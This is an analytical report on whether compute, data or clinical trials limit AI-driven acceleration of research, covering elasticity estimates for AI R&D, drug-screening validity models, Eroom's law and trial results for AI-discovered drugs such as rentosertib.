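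They don't choose between the versions. The raw version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ unchanged. Instead, σ fell sharply.

### What each answer would mean

If σ is about 2.6, a shortage of compute need not stop AI from accelerating its own development. Progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI workforce. If σ is about zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

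For any σ below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then accelerate without limit only if each advance made the next so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually have produced the same acceleration. They find this implausible. Progress could still speed up thirtyfold before reaching the cap under Davidson's θ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83.

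The strength of a compute bottleneck depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, the same compute can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. A one-off improvement in extrapolation would raise the number of useful tests only once. To keep that number rising on a fixed supply of compute as the leading models grew, researchers would have to learn from runs that were smaller and smaller relative to those models.

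### Returns to research effort

A different quantity that often appears in this debate, r, is the number of times AI software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better software provides a proportionally larger AI workforce on the same chips. Each doubling of software quality then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, while progress gradually slows if r is below 1.

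In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90 per cent interval extends below 1. They argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculated that, with the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after 17 months progress would be more than ten times faster than today. This calculation leaves out compute and data bottlenecks. If frontier experiments are essential and σ is near zero, an r of 1.9 doesn't produce a tenfold acceleration, because the extra researchers have nothing to test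 their ideas on.

Estimates of r from past data may also be too high. Compute and research effort grew together, so an estimate can attribute gains to research alone when they also needed more compute. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, greatly improves large training runs but does much less for small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, in which only a factor of about 2.6 came from improvements that worked equally well at every scale. However, estimates of r could also be too low, because most ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

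Tadepalli models a workforce that is only partly automated. For progress to keep accelerating, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and become cheaper to run quickly enough. The model needs a value for σ between research tasks. Lacking a firm estimate, Tadepalli borrowed 0.61 from an economic model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, which drew from a range of plausible inputs. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

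Uncertainty about σ accounted for just 2 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome. This doesn't show that bottlenecks hardly matter, because AI takes over tasks so fast in Tadepalli's model that, with the other inputs at their central values, the first condition holds even when σ is zero. The model also includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments, which is the input in dispute.

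### Evidence from inside AI companies

One can also measure the effect of better AI on research directly, without first estimating σ, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does. In its model, a shortage of human labour, compute or data can weaken the loop in which better AI produces better AI. Any of these shortages would reduce the rise in research output when AI improves.

The authors calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, estimates of how much AI helped with engineering tasks in general were not clearly above zero. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Going from no gain to a fourfold one over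 16 points is about 9 per cent per point.

So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period. The 9 per cent is likely an overestimate, because people tend to exaggerate how much a tool helps them and because faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same factor. But it is an average, and the effect of each point seems to be rising. The calculation can't show whether *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is detecting a shortage of compute, data or human judgement.

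How companies use their own chips is also evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it evidently expected more from the additional AI labour. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero at today's mix of inputs, but it is weak evidence of what would happen with thousands of times more AI researchers.

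Anthropic has published figures on its own automation share. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. In Jones's example, an AI that takes over a quarter of the human tasks can speed up the work at most fourfold, however good it is. The comparison is rough because the company's spending differs from that of the laboratory in the example, but it shows why the remaining tasks still matter.

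Reasoning can still be the scarce input. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Better reasoning would help with problems like these even without more chips.

The strength of a compute bottleneck can also change over time. If training runs stop growing while chips become cheaper, companies can afford more full-scale experiments. The extra term in Whitfill and Wu's frontier equation then becomes a constant, and their two versions agree. So a bottleneck that was severe while training runs grew several-fold a year could ease without any change in how research works.

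### Why history is a poor guide, and what would work better

AI companies hired more people, paid them more, bought more chips and trained larger models at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these changes. Their choices also depend on things that outsiders can't see. For example, if researchers become better at using compute, their wages and their use of compute may both rise, and an economist could mistake this for substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this problem by using local wage levels to isolate changes in price. This worked well statistically for raw compute, but much less well in the frontier version.

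Even perfect data from the past might not be enough to determine σ, because very different values of σ imply similar results when inputs change modestly. The table shows how much faster research becomes when a company adds researchers but no compute, if both inputs have equal weight at the start.

| σ | θ | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
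| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 330 |

Doubling the number of researchers gives almost the same result in every row except the extreme case of zero. With a thousand times as many researchers, the predicted speedup ranges from 2-fold to 330-fold. Forecasts about AI concern the right-hand column, but companies' past experience mostly resembles the columns to its left.

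An experiment could give better evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute their teams receive, so that differences in progress couldn't simply reflect a company's habit of giving its best teams the most compute. If extra researchers helped much more when the team also had extra compute, that would be evidence of a bottleneck. Jones suggests something similar for other fields, using the benchmarks that developers already run on AI. Experimenters would break a research project into tasks, vary how well each task is done, and measure how much one weak task worsens the overall result.

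Randomly assigning staff and chips would be expensive. A cheaper proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But a manager would have to distinguish a speed-up of 1.33 from one of 1.47, and probably nobody can estimate that precisely.

Using AI agents in place of human researchers seems more promising, because a company can run ten agents on a problem or ten thousand, and the experiment would be much closer to the situation people are trying to predict. The experimenters would still have to vary compute as well as the number of agents, because ten thousand copies of one model may have many of the same ideas, and the resulting slowdown could look just like a shortage of chips. If extra compute restores the lost progress, compute was the bottleneck, and if it doesn't, the agents were probably duplicating one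 another's work.

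## When is missing data the limit?

Missing data limits a field when the remaining explanations all predict the existing measurements. Better reasoning then can't show which explanation is right, though it can help researchers decide what to measure next.

### When the evidence cannot choose

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change someone's confidence in two competing hypotheses:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

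The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose people with some disease tend to have high levels of a certain protein. The protein may cause the disease, or the disease may make the body produce the protein. A researcher thinks the two equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. If a patient has a 90 per cent chance of high levels under either hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. Measuring another thousand patients in the same way doesn't help, because each measurement just multiplies the odds by 1. A far more intelligent researcher with the same data and starting odds would also end up at 1 to 1.

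A trial of a drug that blocks the protein could distinguish between the hypotheses. Suppose the trial has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if the protein causes the disease and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. A success would then have a likelihood ratio of 12 and raise the researcher's confidence that the protein is the cause from 50 to 92 per cent. A failure would lower it only to 30 per cent, because a drug can fail for other reasons, such as too low a dose.

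Likelihood ratios of exactly 1 are rare in practice. Often nobody has worked out what the hypotheses imply about data already in an archive, and doing so takes reasoning. Weak evidence also adds up. Fifty observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 each have a combined ratio of about 11 if they are independent, nearly as high as the successful trial's. If all fifty come from the same flawed assay, the later ones add almost nothing to the first.

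In particle physics, which both Kelly and Amodei used as an example, missing data comes close to being the only limit. A theory with an extra particle far too heavy for today's colliders to produce makes almost the same predictions about every experiment so far as a theory without it. Cleverer physicists could discard theories that contradict themselves, but they could also invent new ones that fit the data. Physicists could choose among the remaining theories with a bigger collider, or sometimes by measuring known particles precisely enough to detect the slight influence of a heavier one.

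### Data that people have but do not use

Medicine has plenty of cases where the useful evidence already existed. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 review by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, describes the search for drugs to treat strokes caused by blocked arteries. By 2007, at least 883 candidates had shown some benefit in animals and 97 of them had reached human trials, but only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase had clearly worked. In 19 published animal studies of tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, researchers typically gave it 10 minutes after the stroke began, but patients in the human trials typically received it after five hours.

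Comparing those two delays would have given someone good reason to doubt the trials, without any new experiment. An AI system that reads the whole literature could catch many mismatches like this. That would save money and spare patients useless treatments, but it wouldn't produce a drug that still works after five hours.

Human genetics is a more positive example. People born with a weakened gene give some indication of what a drug that inhibits that gene's protein might do. Drug programmes whose target had such genetic support were roughly twice as likely to succeed in the clinic as other programmes, according to studies collected in Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro. A more recent estimate is 2.6 times, or 3.7 for diseases caused by a single gene. Some of this advantage may exist because companies understand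 those diseases better anyway. Still, it is a large gain from data that researchers often collected for other purposes.

### Why a slightly better test can beat a much bigger search

Before a company gives compounds to people, it ranks them with cheaper tests, such as checking whether they bind to a protein, kill cultured tumour cells or help sick mice. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores correlate with what the compounds later do in patients. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) built a mathematical model of how much this correlation matters.

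In the simplest version of the model, every compound has a test score and a true clinical value. Both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is ρ. The company keeps the compounds that score above a threshold, and a compound is good enough for patients if its true value is above a second threshold. Testing more compounds lets the company be choosier. If it tests 10,000 and keeps one, it can expect that one to be in the top 0.01 per cent of test scores. The model calculates how often a kept compound is good enough.

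Over much of the range Scannell and Bosley examined, raising ρ by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many compounds. In some conditions, it could make up for a hundredfold difference in the number of compounds tested. They expected many people in drug discovery to consider a change of 0.1 small or undetectable.

The 2022 review gives an example in which one compound in 1,000 is good enough. A company that screens 10,000 compounds using a test with a ρ of 0.4 picks a good one 5 per cent of the time. Raising ρ to 0.5 increases this to 10 per cent. To reach 10 per cent with the first test, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many compounds.

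The result can be checked by hand, with every value measured in standard deviations above the average. If one compound in 1,000 is good enough, a good one must have a true value of at least 3.1. A compound in the top 1 in 10,000 on the test scores about 4.0. Its expected true value is its score multiplied by ρ, so it is 1.6 with the old test (ρ = 0.4) and 2.0 with the new one (ρ = 0.5). True values vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), or about 0.9 in both cases. To be good enough, the compound must therefore exceed its expected value by 1.5 with the old test and by 1.1 with the new one. The chances of this are about 5 and 10 per cent, respectively.

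Screening 400,000 compounds raises the winner's score only from 4.0 to 4.8, because very high scores are rare on a bell curve. Multiplying 4.8 by 0.4 gives 1.9, close to the better test's result with 10,000 compounds. The table applies the same calculation to several cases.

| Correlation ρ | Compounds screened | Typical score of the winner | Its expected true value | Chance it is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
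| 0.4 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 400,000 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 10 million | 5.4 | 1.1 | 2% |

The last two rows come from the history of antibiotics. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably a few hundred dyes, partly in infected mice, and found Prontosil, which became the first sulfa drug. Decades later the drug company GSK ran 67 screening campaigns of up to 500,000 compounds each and found no broad-spectrum antibiotic worth testing in people. Scannell and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that the modern tests were less valid. Those tests used isolated bacterial proteins, and a compound that binds to a purified protein may never get inside a living bacterium, whereas a compound that cured an infected mouse had already done so.

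This explanation is plausible but hard to prove. GSK wanted drugs that would work against many kinds of bacteria, a harder task than Domagk's. Nobody measured the correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 either. Such correlations are hard to measure because companies rarely test low-scoring compounds in people, so they don't learn how many would have worked. Distinguishing a ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of compounds. The model therefore shows that a modest fall in validity could have cancelled out huge gains in screening speed, but not that it did.

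Scannell and Bosley also suggest why poor tests remain in use. Good tests of stomach-acid drugs, for example, led to safe and effective medicines, and companies then had little reason to look for more. Poor tests never led to effective treatments, so researchers kept using them. If this is right, the diseases that still lack treatments are disproportionately those with misleading existing data.

A new way to test drugs can quickly speed up progress against a disease. Researchers isolated the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but struggled to grow it in cultured cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. About ten years later, a team created "replicons", shortened viral genomes that copy themselves reliably inside cells. Companies used them to screen and refine the drugs that now cure the infection.

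### What this implies for AI

If AI mainly lets companies design and screen more compounds, its value depends on the test used to choose among them. Under the table's assumptions, screening 10,000 compounds instead of 200 raises the chance of a good one from 11 per cent to just over half when ρ is 0.8, but only from about 0.5 to 1 per cent when ρ is 0.2.

Scannell applied this point to AI in his 2026 interview with Decoding Bio. In many parts of biology, he said, computation is limited by data rather than algorithms, and new data are often slow to produce. He said some early AI drug companies had chosen assays because they were convenient to automate, not because they resembled human disease. But he was enthusiastic about an approach he called "quality plus quantity", in which a company first develops a test that captures the right biology and then uses AI to get more out of it.

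AI could also raise ρ by combining existing tests. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value. If their errors are independent, the average of their scores has a correlation of 0.63, a large improvement that requires no new laboratory work. If the tests share most of their errors and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, averaging them gives only 0.53, and adding more tests of that kind can never raise it above 0.56. Better analysis can't get past that limit, so somebody has to develop a test that has different errors.

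Scannell co-founded his company, Etheros, after seeing positive results for its type of compound in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies of macaques, rats, mice and pigs. The animals' conditions ranged from a crushed spine to a genetic form of motor neurone disease. These animal models are likely to mislead for different reasons, which Scannell calls "uncorrelated wrongness", so their agreement is stronger evidence than 12 similar mouse studies would be. However, Scannell has a financial interest in the conclusion, and all 12 studies were in animals.

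### Protein shapes and living cells

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, is probably the best-known success of AI in biology. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been adding measured structures to since 1971. Physics largely determines how a protein folds, so data from one species help predict structures in another. Proteins that share as little as 20 to 25 per cent of their sequence routinely have the same fold, according to Deep Phenotype. Researchers could also check each prediction against a measured structure.

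AlphaFold supports both sides of the argument about data. It needed protein structures from decades of experiments. But much of that data had existed for years before anyone could predict structures so well, so for part of that time what was missing was a good method. Someone in 2015 who blamed slow progress on missing data would have been at least partly wrong.

The corresponding problem for cells is to predict how they respond to a change, such as a researcher switching off a gene or adding a drug. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) calls this the "cell perturbation prediction problem" and considers it key to finding what new drugs should act on.

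One public collection has data on 169 million human cells, or about 94 million without duplicates. But most entries in such atlases describe cells as they are, not how they respond to an intervention. Xaira Therapeutics has published data on 25.6 million cells in which it turned down individual genes, and another dataset, Tahoe-100M, covers about 1,100 drug treatments in 50 cancer cell lines. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred cell types, which gives roughly ten million possible experiments that pair one gene with one cell type. Deep Phenotype estimates that existing data fall short of this by a factor of about a thousand.

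That estimate looks too high for single genes. If Xaira's dataset covers nearly every gene in each of its 16 cellular contexts, it alone contains about 300,000 combinations, and the gap is closer to thirtyfold. Pairs of genes give at least ten billion combinations, and disease, dose and timing multiply that number further. But researchers don't need to measure every combination, just as AlphaFold didn't need the structure of every protein. A good cell model would predict most of the unmeasured combinations, though how many it can predict has to be tested.

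### How well do cell models work?

The results so far are modest. Developers compare their models with deliberately simple rules. One rule predicts that every treated cell will look like the average treated cell in the training data. Another predicts the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each one alone. A model that can't beat these rules has learned little about how particular genes work.

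*VCBench* (April 2026), a benchmark, notes that simple linear rules and averages can match or outperform more complex models in some settings. Complex models can score better on measures of the response to a specific intervention, while simple rules can match the data well overall but misidentify which genes changed. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) found that large models pretrained on single-cell data retained only limited information about the effects of interventions. When two genes were changed at once, the paper's own model narrowly beat the additive rule, by 0.449 to 0.442 on one measure.

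The simple rules were still competitive that autumn. In October, *MRFlow* (2026) included two averages and a basic regression among its comparisons because such methods can be "highly competitive". In November, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) still described simple baselines as often matching advanced models. It addressed the hardest version of the problem, in the Virtual Cell Challenge, where a model must predict responses in a cell type for which it has seen no interventions.

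A model can fail for lack of data, but also because its design is poor or the scoring rewards the wrong thing. The November paper notes that common measures can favour changes shared by all interventions over the specific effect of each one. *PertReason* (2026) found that training a model to explain the biological mechanism narrowed some of the gaps that appeared when the model moved from genetic changes to drugs, or from single interventions to combinations. This suggests that models can still learn more from existing data.

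The best test is to add data. If models trained on twice as many cell types predict new types much better, while redesigned models trained on the old data don't, then data are the limit. An early sign of this comes from X-Cell, a model that Xaira trained on its unusually broad dataset. It reportedly predicts responses in immune cells taken directly from human donors, even though it wasn't trained on examples of those responses. But X-Cell is also very large, so its success can't be credited to the data alone.

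### Waiting for patients

Even with a perfect model of a cell, researchers would still have to find out how a drug affects a person, which usually takes a trial. This creates a loop, because better predictions of which drugs will work require trial results, and companies use their existing predictions to decide which trials to run.

Deep Phenotype uses a standard model of drug development in which preparation takes 12 months, Phase I 18 months and Phase II 30 months, so a team waits about five years after choosing a compound for the first substantial evidence of whether it helps patients. If each round of learning depends on the last, the team can complete three rounds in 15 years. By contrast, an AI system that writes software can run its code and correct a mistake in minutes.

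Trial results are also a biased sample, because they come from compounds that did well in earlier tests and provide little evidence about those that companies rejected. Many projects end for commercial or other reasons unrelated to whether the earlier tests were right. Scannell and colleagues add that companies may have too little incentive to investigate why a drug failed.

A faster marker, such as a blood test or brain scan, can give researchers answers sooner, but only after they have shown that it predicts the outcome they care about. To show this, they generally have to observe both the marker and the later outcome across several drugs, so someone has to wait for the outcome at least once. In *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz draws on his experience in experimental medicine at Merck to explain how much evidence a team wanted before it would end a project because of such a marker.

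Money doesn't fully solve this either, because whoever pays for a better test may not profit from it. Oncology researchers told Scannell that they knew their models were poor. But if they built a better one and published early trial data, competitors would learn which target it had identified and could make their own drugs against that target. Scannell and Shaywitz see a role for groups of companies that share the cost.

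Reasoning can still help within this loop. Companies have already tested thousands of drugs in people, and Scannell and colleagues propose retesting such drugs in the laboratory to find out which tests would have predicted the human results. They also propose judging laboratory models by how closely they resemble the human disease. For Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that an expert would need several weeks to set the criteria and another week or two to assess each rodent model. This work is mostly reading and judgement, so AI could make it much cheaper. Retesting drugs works only for diseases where many drugs have been tested in people, and it is least useful where every drug has failed.

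### Does AI draw scientists towards data?

If AI works best on topics with plentiful data, scientists who use it may move to those topics. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural-science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by 4.6 per cent with AI use, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues concluded that research using AI was moving towards the areas richest in data.

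The study compares scientists who chose to use AI with scientists who didn't, so it can't establish that AI caused the difference. Scientists in data-rich fields had more reason to adopt AI. The papers also span earlier generations of AI, and today's language models may have different effects. A contraction of 4.6 per cent is fairly small, but one would expect an expansion if AI were opening up neglected questions.

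*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), by Shaywitz, Scannell and others, models the effects of equal improvements at different points in drug development. Shaywitz reports that better odds of clinical success, especially around Phase II, would help most. Much AI work instead focuses on finding ligands, molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of labelled examples. Databases list more than a million active ligands, but only thousands of drugs have reached the market.

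Choosing topics that already have plenty of data can be sensible for an individual scientist, because better reasoning gets results soonest there. But if many scientists do this, data shortages elsewhere could last longer, since fewer people would work on the missing measurements. AI's overall effect could also look larger than it is, if people judge it by the topics where it does best.

### Getting by with less data

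One answer to the data argument is that better reasoners need fewer experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 hypotheses is true. Testing them one at a time could take 999 experiments, but if each experiment rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten are enough. Better reasoning alone thus cuts the number of experiments about a hundredfold, which is probably the strongest reason to expect AI to speed up fields that are short of data. But if any of the hypotheses could be true and each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer, even the most intelligent experimenter can't guarantee finding the true one in fewer than ten. Real experiments are also noisy, and an experiment that splits the hypotheses evenly may be impossible or unethical.

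Pooling data is another option, but it helps with some problems more than others. It worked for protein folding because folding is so similar across species, but it works less well for Alzheimer's disease. Deep Phenotype cites a study in which the two most widely used mouse models reproduced only about 30 per cent of the protein changes seen in patients, or 42 per cent after researchers added other features of the disease. More data from those mice won't reveal the missing changes. Shaywitz warns that combining human data from different laboratories is also risky, because the same experiment can give different results in two places for reasons nobody recorded.

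AI may also learn to do more with few examples, as people do when they apply knowledge from one field to another. This is hard to rule out, and the X-Cell result is weak evidence for it. But that knowledge must come from the model's earlier data, and if nothing in that data bears on the difference between two hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is still 1.

Finally, medicine may not need a complete understanding of biology. The blog Nintil argues that we are far from having one, "but that's okay", and even Koller, who thinks poor understanding of disease is the main bottleneck, says that targeted models would be enough to make medicines. The history of antidepressants supports this view. According to an article by Raminderpal Singh and Scannell in Drug Target Review, researchers discovered every major class by giving compounds to people and observing the effects. The discoveries depended on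 these tests in patients rather than on a good theory of depression.

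## Has faster drug design brought medicines sooner?

Faster drug design has not brought medicines sooner so far. Companies that design drugs with AI report choosing a compound at least a year sooner than usual. Yet according to *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), drug development as a whole took as long in 2025 as at any point in the past decade. Drug research is also the main historical case for the bottleneck argument, because for sixty years its tools became faster and cheaper while each new drug cost more.

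### Eroom's law

In a 2012 paper, Scannell and three co-authors counted how many new drugs the FDA approved for every billion dollars the industry spent on research and development, adjusted for inflation. The number fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the exponential improvement of computer chips.

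Over the same period, researchers gained DNA sequencing, automated screening of compounds, computer-aided drug design and better ways to determine protein structures. Many of these tools became orders of magnitude cheaper, as Scannell notes in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, and DNA sequencing improved even faster than computer chips did.

The number of drugs approved each year stayed between about 20 and 30 until around 2010, while spending per drug rose sharply. Eroom's law therefore describes cost and is only indirect evidence about speed. Better tools didn't produce more drugs per dollar, but that doesn't mean each drug took longer to arrive.

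Approvals are also a crude measure of success. A Covid vaccine that billions of people receive counts the same as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life, and an approval today requires different evidence from one in the 1960s. But financial measures show the same trend. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its research spending, whereas Scannell reports that its research spending now exceeds its net income.

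### Why cheaper tools did not help

A bottleneck can explain why better tools brought little benefit, but not why the number of drugs developed per billion dollars fell a hundredfold. If trials had limited drug development all along and nothing else had changed, a billion dollars would have bought at least as many drugs in 2010 as in 1950. Something else must have become harder or more expensive.

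Scannell puts much of the blame on the success of earlier drugs. When a patent expires, generic versions often settle at about a tenth of the branded price. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 per cent today. Any new drug for a disease they treat has to improve on one that is both effective and very cheap, which pushes research towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where past efforts have mostly failed and laboratory tests have low predictive validity.

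Companies also gave up some productive methods for good reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors used many patients as "experimental material". This may have been an extremely efficient way to find drugs, but it would horrify people now.

Scannell sees no shortage of possible compounds, biological targets or ideas for treatments. In 2018 companies had around 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, despite the poor laboratory models behind them. This gives some support to the premise that a lack of ideas is not what limits drug development. But companies would also have many candidates, most of which fail, if they had plenty of plausible ideas and few good ones. A better reasoner might be able to identify the good ones, if the existing data allow it.

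The downward trend stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have since roughly doubled, and approvals per dollar have risen modestly. Scannell attributes much of this to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a rare disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a laboratory model that predicts their response to a drug fairly well. But the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so the doubling overstates the benefit to public health. The improvement also began before modern AI, and Scannell attributes it to better knowledge of particular diseases, not faster chemistry.

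He expects AI to have a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term, because it has made the most progress on steps that rarely limit how fast drugs are developed. He wrote this before today's models existed, so trial results are a better guide than his forecast.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

New drugs go through three phases of testing in people. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose, Phase II looks for early signs of benefit, and Phase III tests whether larger groups also benefit.

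*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), research by the consulting firm BCG, provides the best-known count. It found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase I. The usual rate is 40 to 65 per cent, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). In Phase II, about 40 per cent of the AI drugs succeeded, close to the historical average.

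These percentages come from very few drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Only 24 had Phase I results and 10 had Phase II results, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

Roland, a research director at the data and clinical-trial company IQVIA, reports more recent figures. They compare AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies over the latest three-year period with programmes at similar companies that didn't use AI, which is fairer than comparing them with a historical average. The AI programmes succeeded 75 per cent of the time in Phase I, which Roland calls a substantial advantage, and did about as well as the others in Phase II.

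| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, AI-discovered drugs | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 95% interval for that rate | 68–97% | 12–74% |
| Historical average | 40–65% | About 40% |
| Roland, AI-enabled programmes at small companies | 75% | On a par with similar companies |

The early Phase II figure establishes little because the sample is so small. Four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate far below the historical average or nearly twice that average. Distinguishing a rate of 60 per cent from one of 40 per cent with reasonable confidence would require Phase II results for about 50 drugs. The Phase I advantage is more convincing, since even the bottom of its interval is above the historical range.

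IQVIA runs trials for drug companies, so it has a commercial interest in optimism about drug development. It promotes those services alongside *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), a video about the same findings. But Roland also says that the AI sample was relatively small, that too few programmes had reached Phase III to analyse, and that success rates across the industry hadn't changed.

### What a Phase I success is worth

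The pattern makes sense if AI is good at designing molecules but has not yet made it easier to find out what causes a disease. Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether it is toxic and how long it stays in the body. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains.

Selection may also explain part of the Phase I advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes involve well-understood biology and kinds of chemistry that are less likely to cause safety problems. Such drugs should do well in Phase I whether or not AI designed them.

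The label "AI-discovered" covers very different things. Jayatunga and colleagues included vaccines, old drugs for which AI had found a new use, and compounds aimed at targets that AI had identified. AI helped with one step in some cases and was involved throughout in others. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many of the results came from the companies themselves, which have more reason to announce a success than a failure.

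"Success" is hard to define. For example, the AI-designed compound DSP-1181 appeared safe in Phase I, but its developers still dropped it. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* uses this case to show that a quickly designed drug may still fail to advance, and concludes that AI compounds have progressed through trials at rates similar to other drugs. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Phase I figures above, and different definitions of success may explain some of the disagreement.

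Of 100 ordinary drugs that enter Phase I, about 52 pass, and 21 of those also pass Phase II. If the Phase I advantage is real and the Phase II success rate stays at 40 per cent, an 88 per cent success rate in Phase I would raise the number that pass both to 35. Getting two thirds more drugs from the same number of starts would be a large gain if companies are short of safe compounds.

But 88 drugs now need Phase II trials instead of 52. Each trial is no more likely to succeed than before, so if the industry can afford only a fixed number of them, it won't get more drugs. We would expect this if the bottleneck came after molecule design.

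AI-discovered drugs have also had some prominent failures. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI, which didn't get beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes disappointing efficacy results for Recursion's REC-994. Most drugs fail, so a few failures are no more surprising than a few successes. Following individual drugs is more useful for seeing how long each stage of development takes.

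### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within a few years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Other companies had studied TNIK mainly as a cancer target, so the drug is a better test of AI's grasp of biology than most.

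Insilico went from identifying the target to choosing a compound in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The company says this usually takes two and a half to four years. It then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people and in a separate Phase I trial in China.

The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo.

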